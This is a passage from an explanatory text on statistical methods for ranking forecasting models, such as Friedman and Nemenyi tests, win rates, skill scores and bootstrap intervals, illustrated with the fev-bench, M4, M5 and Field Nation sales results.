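The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. With m models and n tasks, let Rⱼ be the sum of model j's ranks. If all the models were equally good, each sum would be around n(m + 1)/2, and the statistic

S = 12 / (n m (m + 1)) × Σ (Rⱼ − n(m + 1)/2)²

would roughly follow a chi-squared distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. In the example the sums run from 7 to 11 around an expected 9, so S is 1.33, far below the 9.49 needed to reject at the 5% level.

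When the Friedman test does reject, researchers often turn to the Nemenyi test. It treats two models as different if their average ranks are further apart than a critical difference:

z × √(m(m + 1) / 6n)

The threshold z accounts for the number of pairs of models compared and is about 2.81 for five models. The critical difference is then 1.4 with 20 tasks and 3.6 with three, close to the largest possible gap of 4 between two average ranks.

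The result of comparing two models by average rank also depends on which other models are in the pool. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, constructed a case in which models A and B each win ten of 20 tasks by the same margin, so they are indistinguishable when compared on their own. Three more models are then added, two of which always beat A but beat B only on the tasks where B does badly. This moves the average ranks of A and B 1.5 apart, and the mean-ranks test finds a significant difference.

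A researcher who enters a new model along with several weaker variants of it can easily widen the gap in rank between the new model and an outside rival. On tasks that the new model wins, the variants push the rival further down the ranking. On tasks that the rival wins, the variants finish below the new model and don't affect its rank.

Adding models to a comparison can also hide a real difference between two of them. In a simulation with 20 tasks, Benavoli and colleagues compared two models whose average performance differed by 1.5 standard deviations. A test that used only those two models detected the difference 94% of the time. When three much better models were added, the Nemenyi test detected it 4.6% of the time, because its formula assumes a variance five times as large for five models as for two.

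They recommend tests that use only the two models' own scores. The sign test counts how many tasks each model wins. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also ranks the differences by size, which gives it more power, but it assumes that the differences are symmetrically distributed. Differences in log score tend to be asymmetric, with small gains and an occasional very large loss, so the sign test is safer for densities. It still ignores the size of the loss. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) points out the same weakness in the Nemenyi test.

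### Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores

A win rate is easier to interpret than an average rank. In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models on 100 forecasting tasks from energy, retail, economics and other fields. They define a model's average win rate as the chance that it beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task, with a tie counting as half a win.

They show that this is the average rank on another scale. A model ranked r among M models beats all but r − 1 of its M − 1 rivals, so averaging over tasks gives

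win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

For model A in the example, that is 1 − 1.33/4, or 67%.

Bradley–Terry scores, familiar from chess as Elo ratings, give each model a skill θ and assume that

chance that j beats k = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(θⱼ − θₖ)))

where λ only sets the scale. Fitting the skills by maximum likelihood makes each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every model runs every task, all of them face the same opponents. A model with a higher skill then has a better expected record against each common rival, and in its own match with the lower-skilled model, so it must also have more wins. Average rank, win rate and Bradley–Terry score therefore always put the models in the same order, and agreement among the three is no extra evidence.

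The proof fails if some models skip tasks. In the five-target exercise, for instance, BART has usable log scores in only 18 of the 20 cells. A model that ran only against weak rivals could have a high win rate, which the Bradley–Terry formula would correct for. Shchur and colleagues instead fill the gaps. If a model crashes, it receives the score of a baseline that repeats the value from a season earlier. If a pretrained model was trained on a task's data, it receives the score of an older pretrained model that was not.

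### Skill scores and intervals

To recover the size of the differences, Shchur and colleagues also report a skill score. They divide each model's error on a task by the baseline's, limit the ratio to between 0.01 and 100, and take the geometric mean over the tasks:

skill = 1 − exp(average of log(error ratio))

With the geometric mean, a doubled error on one task cancels a halved error on another. It also makes the ranking independent of the choice of baseline, as long as no ratio reaches the limits.

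The table shows some of their results in percent. The probabilistic columns use the pinball loss at the nine deciles, and the point columns use the absolute error. Both are scaled by the typical error of the seasonal baseline on past data.

| Model | Win rate, probabilistic | Skill, probabilistic | Win rate, point | Skill, point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 91.4 | 47.3 | 87.2 | 35.5 |
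| TiRex (pretrained) | 83.3 | 42.6 | 77.0 | 30.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 79.6 | 42.2 | 76.1 | 30.2 |
| DeepAR | 44.2 | 29.1 | 38.6 | 17.5 |
| AutoETS (exponential smoothing) | 33.0 | −26.8 | 33.1 | 2.3 |
| Seasonal baseline | 19.6 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

AutoETS wins more often than the seasonal baseline, but its typical probabilistic error is 27% larger. Its point forecasts are slightly better than the baseline's, so the larger error must come from the spread of its forecasts, which was also the problem with BART's and DeepAR's densities in the macroeconomic exercise. DeepAR does reasonably well here. One reason may be that deciles barely test the outer tails, where its macroeconomic densities failed.

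The skill score can't use log scores, but the mean gain in nats serves the same purpose because it is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the density ratios. Capping the ratio at 100 would limit a loss to 4.6 nats. That would understate DeepAR's loss in its worst macroeconomic cell (−6.15), which a study of robustness needs to show in full.

Shchur and colleagues estimate uncertainty by resampling the 100 tasks with replacement 1,000 times, recomputing each pair's win rate and skill score, and reporting the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. They prefer these intervals to Nemenyi groups because the Nemenyi test is often conservative and shows only whether two models differ significantly, while an interval also shows how large the difference is. They compute intervals for pairs of models because an interval around one model's overall score ignores that the same tasks are hard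 for all the models. Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of every other model, but the order of TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 could easily reverse on another set of tasks.

Resampling treats the tasks as independent draws, so Shchur and colleagues avoid reusing a dataset at several horizons, though some datasets appear at several frequencies. The macroeconomic cells overlap much more. Resampling HNN's five target averages instead of its 20 cells gives an interval of about 0 to 0.36 nats for its mean gain, and even that is probably too narrow because there are only five values.

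### Regressions on model features

Pooled results can also show which features of a model improve its forecasts. In *How is Machine Learning Useful for Macroeconomic Forecasting?*, Goulet Coulombe, Leroux and colleagues (2020) forecast five monthly US variables at five horizons over almost 40 years. Their models differ in whether they allow nonlinear relationships, how they limit overfitting, how their settings are chosen, and which loss they minimise in estimation.

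They turn each squared error into an R², one minus the error divided by the target's variance, so that results for different targets have the same scale. They then run

R² = α × feature + effect of the date, target and horizon + error

The middle term captures whatever made a month hard to forecast for every model, as in autumn 2008. The coefficient α is the average improvement from adding the feature. For one target, one horizon and two models that differ only in that feature, testing whether α is zero amounts to a Diebold–Mariano test.

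Allowing for nonlinear relationships improved forecasts of all five variables, most of all at long horizons. The gains were larger when uncertainty was high, credit was tight or a housing bubble was bursting. None of the methods tested for handling hundreds of predictors improved on the standard factor model. These results are averages for point forecasts, so they don't show whether a feature also causes occasional very large errors.

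The approach would suit densities well. Regressing log scores on the type of variance model, with the same fixed effects, would separate the contribution of HNN's safeguards from that of its network. The version of HNN with DeepAR's memory cells is a small experiment of this kind.

### The M4 competition

The M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis started in the 1980s, test methods on far more series than macroeconomists have. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) covers 61 methods and 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl won with a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network. Combinations of methods did best overall, which the organisers list as their first main finding in the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*.

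Goulet Coulombe applied his risk-adjusted ratios to the 48,000 monthly series, treating each series as a cell. The benchmark is a random walk with a seasonal adjustment where needed, and the error is MASE, the mean absolute error divided by that of a seasonal no-change forecast on past data. Some of the results are:

| Method | Mean gain (%) | Spread | Sharpe | Sortino | Omega | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
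| Winning hybrid | 11.6 | 71.3 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| Entry 245 | 10.7 | 71.2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 1.50 | 0.23 |
| Entry 237 | 9.5 | 73.4 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 1.43 | 0.04 |
| ARIMA | 7.0 | 75.6 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.29 | 0.39 |
| Exponential smoothing | 5.2 | 77.4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.21 | 0.10 |
| Entry 104 | 4.8 | 77.7 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 1.19 | 0.39 |

For all 15 methods he lists, the Sharpe, Sortino and Omega ratios give the same order as the mean gain, apart from ties. The best mean gain is 2.4 times the worst, but the spreads all lie between 71 and 78, so dividing by them barely affects the order. Much of the spread probably comes from the series, since every method records a huge percentage loss where the benchmark happened to be nearly exact.

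Goulet Coulombe adds that a method which does well on such varied series is unlikely to fail catastrophically on any of them. With 48,000 series, each kind of problem also comes up many times, so a method's mean already reflects how often it occurs.

The macroeconomic exercise has neither property. On point forecasts, the spreads ran from 10 to 22 and several means were close together, so the ranking depended on the metric. BART overtook HNN on the Sharpe ratio, and DeepAR overtook the Bayesian linear model on the Sortino ratio. If the cells were independent, the standard error of HNN's mean gain would be about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the M4 winner. On density forecasts, the mean and the Sharpe ratio agreed because BART's and DeepAR's failures were large enough to pull their means far down as well.

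The Sharpe ratios are not comparable between the two exercises. An M4 cell is one series forecast from a single date, while a macroeconomic cell averages more than 50 quarters, so the M4 winner's 0.16 cannot be judged against HNN's 0.85 for point forecasts.

Changing the error measure also changed the M4 winner. OWA averages MASE and a percentage error, each relative to the benchmark. On this measure, entry 237 had the largest mean gain (18.7%, against 15.7% for the hybrid) and a higher Sharpe ratio than the hybrid (0.42 against 0.37). For the official results, the organisers averaged the errors over all the series before dividing by the benchmark's average error, which gives less weight to series where the benchmark was nearly exact.

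Rankings by average and worst-case error can differ even in a large collection of series. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025), in *ModelRadar*, scored 24 methods on 75,797 series, 72,000 of them from M4. They report each method's average error and its expected shortfall, which is its average error on the tenth of the series where it does worst. NHITS, a neural network, was best on both measures. Exponential smoothing came second on average and won about as often as NHITS when small differences counted as ties, but it did noticeably worse on its worst tenth. LightGBM ranked poorly on average but second on the worst tenth. Reporting a win rate and an expected shortfall takes only two columns and would have revealed every failure in this section.

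### Distributions in M4 and M5

M4 also asked for 95% prediction intervals. The interval score charges for the width of the interval and adds 40 times the distance by which an outcome falls outside it, with everything scaled as in MASE. The organisers also measured how far each method's coverage was from 95%, as the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page explains. *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* (2019) lists the leading entries:

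| Entry | Interval score (lower is better) | Coverage error, all series (points) | Coverage error, yearly series (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl (winning hybrid) | 11.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Montero-Manso and co-authors | 13.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Doornik and co-authors | 14.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| Exponential smoothing (benchmark) | 15.0 | 4.0 | 11.1 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 15.1 | 6.8 | 16.4 |

The hybrid's intervals were almost perfectly calibrated, and its score was 23% better than the exponential smoothing benchmark's. The benchmark was reasonably calibrated on quarterly and monthly data but badly calibrated on yearly series. An interval gives only two points of the distribution, so the results don't show whether the hybrid's tails had the right shape.

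*The M5 uncertainty competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which teams forecast nine quantiles for 42,840 series of Walmart sales, from single products in single stores up to the company total. *Forecasting with trees* (2021) reports that tree-based methods took most of the top places. Many of the best teams used trees to forecast the quantiles directly, whereas BART's trees forecast only the centre of the distribution.

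The choice of distribution accounted for much of the gain on individual products, whose daily sales are small whole numbers. *M5 Competition Uncertainty* (2021) found that simple count distributions such as the Poisson beat ARIMA, the contest's best benchmark, by about 8%. Selecting among several distributions raised the gain to more than 10%. The best entries beat ARIMA by about 12% on these products.

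The scoring rule also affected the M5 ranking systematically. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) converted the published quantiles of the top 50 teams into densities and ranked the teams again. The log score favoured teams with wider forecasts, while the CRPS favoured teams with narrower ones.

The same pattern holds for normal densities. The log score penalises a density half the right width more than one twice the right width. The CRPS penalises the wider one more, by an average of 0.09 times the true standard deviation, compared with 0.05 for the narrower one. When no forecast has exactly the right width, the log score therefore tends to favour wider densities and the CRPS narrower ones. The M5 teams submitted only quantiles, so their log scores also depend on the tails added when the quantiles were converted to densities.

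### How evaluation choices change the winner

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, kept the models and the data fixed and varied only the evaluation. Their employer, Field Nation, runs a marketplace for technical repair work, and they forecast its monthly sales with 24 methods. The company's own method takes the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. They scored it on total sales and again customer by customer:

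| | Total sales | Each customer |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Forecast dates | 22 | 8 |
| Errors pooled in the Diebold–Mariano test | 126 | 66,068 |
| Rank of the company's method | 2 of 19 | 23 of 25 |
| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |

The company's method still fell from second to seventeenth when both columns covered the same 19 methods and dates. Total sales typically move by 7% of their average level in a month, while the median customer's move by 32%. Adding up the customers cancels most of the variation that could separate a good method from a poor one. GDP is also a total, which may be one reason so few methods beat an autoregression on it by a significant margin.

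With tens of thousands of pooled errors, almost any difference is significant in a Diebold–Mariano test. The errors are also not independent, because one month's shock affects many customers. Islam and Mohammed therefore averaged the differences within each calendar month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods stayed significantly better, so counting the same shock many times did not explain the result.

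Testing on one forecast date per customer, rather than several, changes which differences between methods are significant. Each customer contributes up to eight forecasts, which the Friedman and Nemenyi tests wrongly treat as independent. Using one randomly chosen date per customer widens the critical difference in average rank from 0.37 to 0.92. The order of the methods hardly changes (rank correlation 0.98), but on the published average ranks, the number of methods that don't differ significantly from the leader rises from four to six. The company's method is also no longer significantly better than repeating last year's figure, because the gap of 0.87 between them is smaller than the new critical difference.

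Scoring intervals instead of point forecasts changes the ranking of methods again. Islam and Mohammed used the same procedure to build each method's intervals from its past errors. The correlation between the interval and point-forecast rankings was only 0.39, and 0.02 for customers who buy rarely. The company's nominal 95% intervals contained about 92% of outcomes for customers with smooth demand and 74% for those with irregular demand.

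The exercise was then repeated on monthly totals of the M5 data, with a method like the company's and six simple alternatives. The company-style method came first on total sales and last on individual products. On Australian tourism data, where the individual series are already smooth, it again fell from first to last, but only one of the six alternatives was significantly better. The earlier finding about intervals held only in part, because coverage was again poor for irregular products but the point and interval rankings agreed much more closely, with a correlation of 0.89.

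They also measured the gain from choosing methods separately for each customer. Averaging the three methods that did best on a customer's earlier forecasts closed 55% of the gap between always using the company's method and picking the best method with hindsight. Using DeepAR for every customer with enough history closed 52%. The network that failed on a few hundred quarters of macroeconomic data had the lowest average error here, where it could learn from more than a thousand related series at once.
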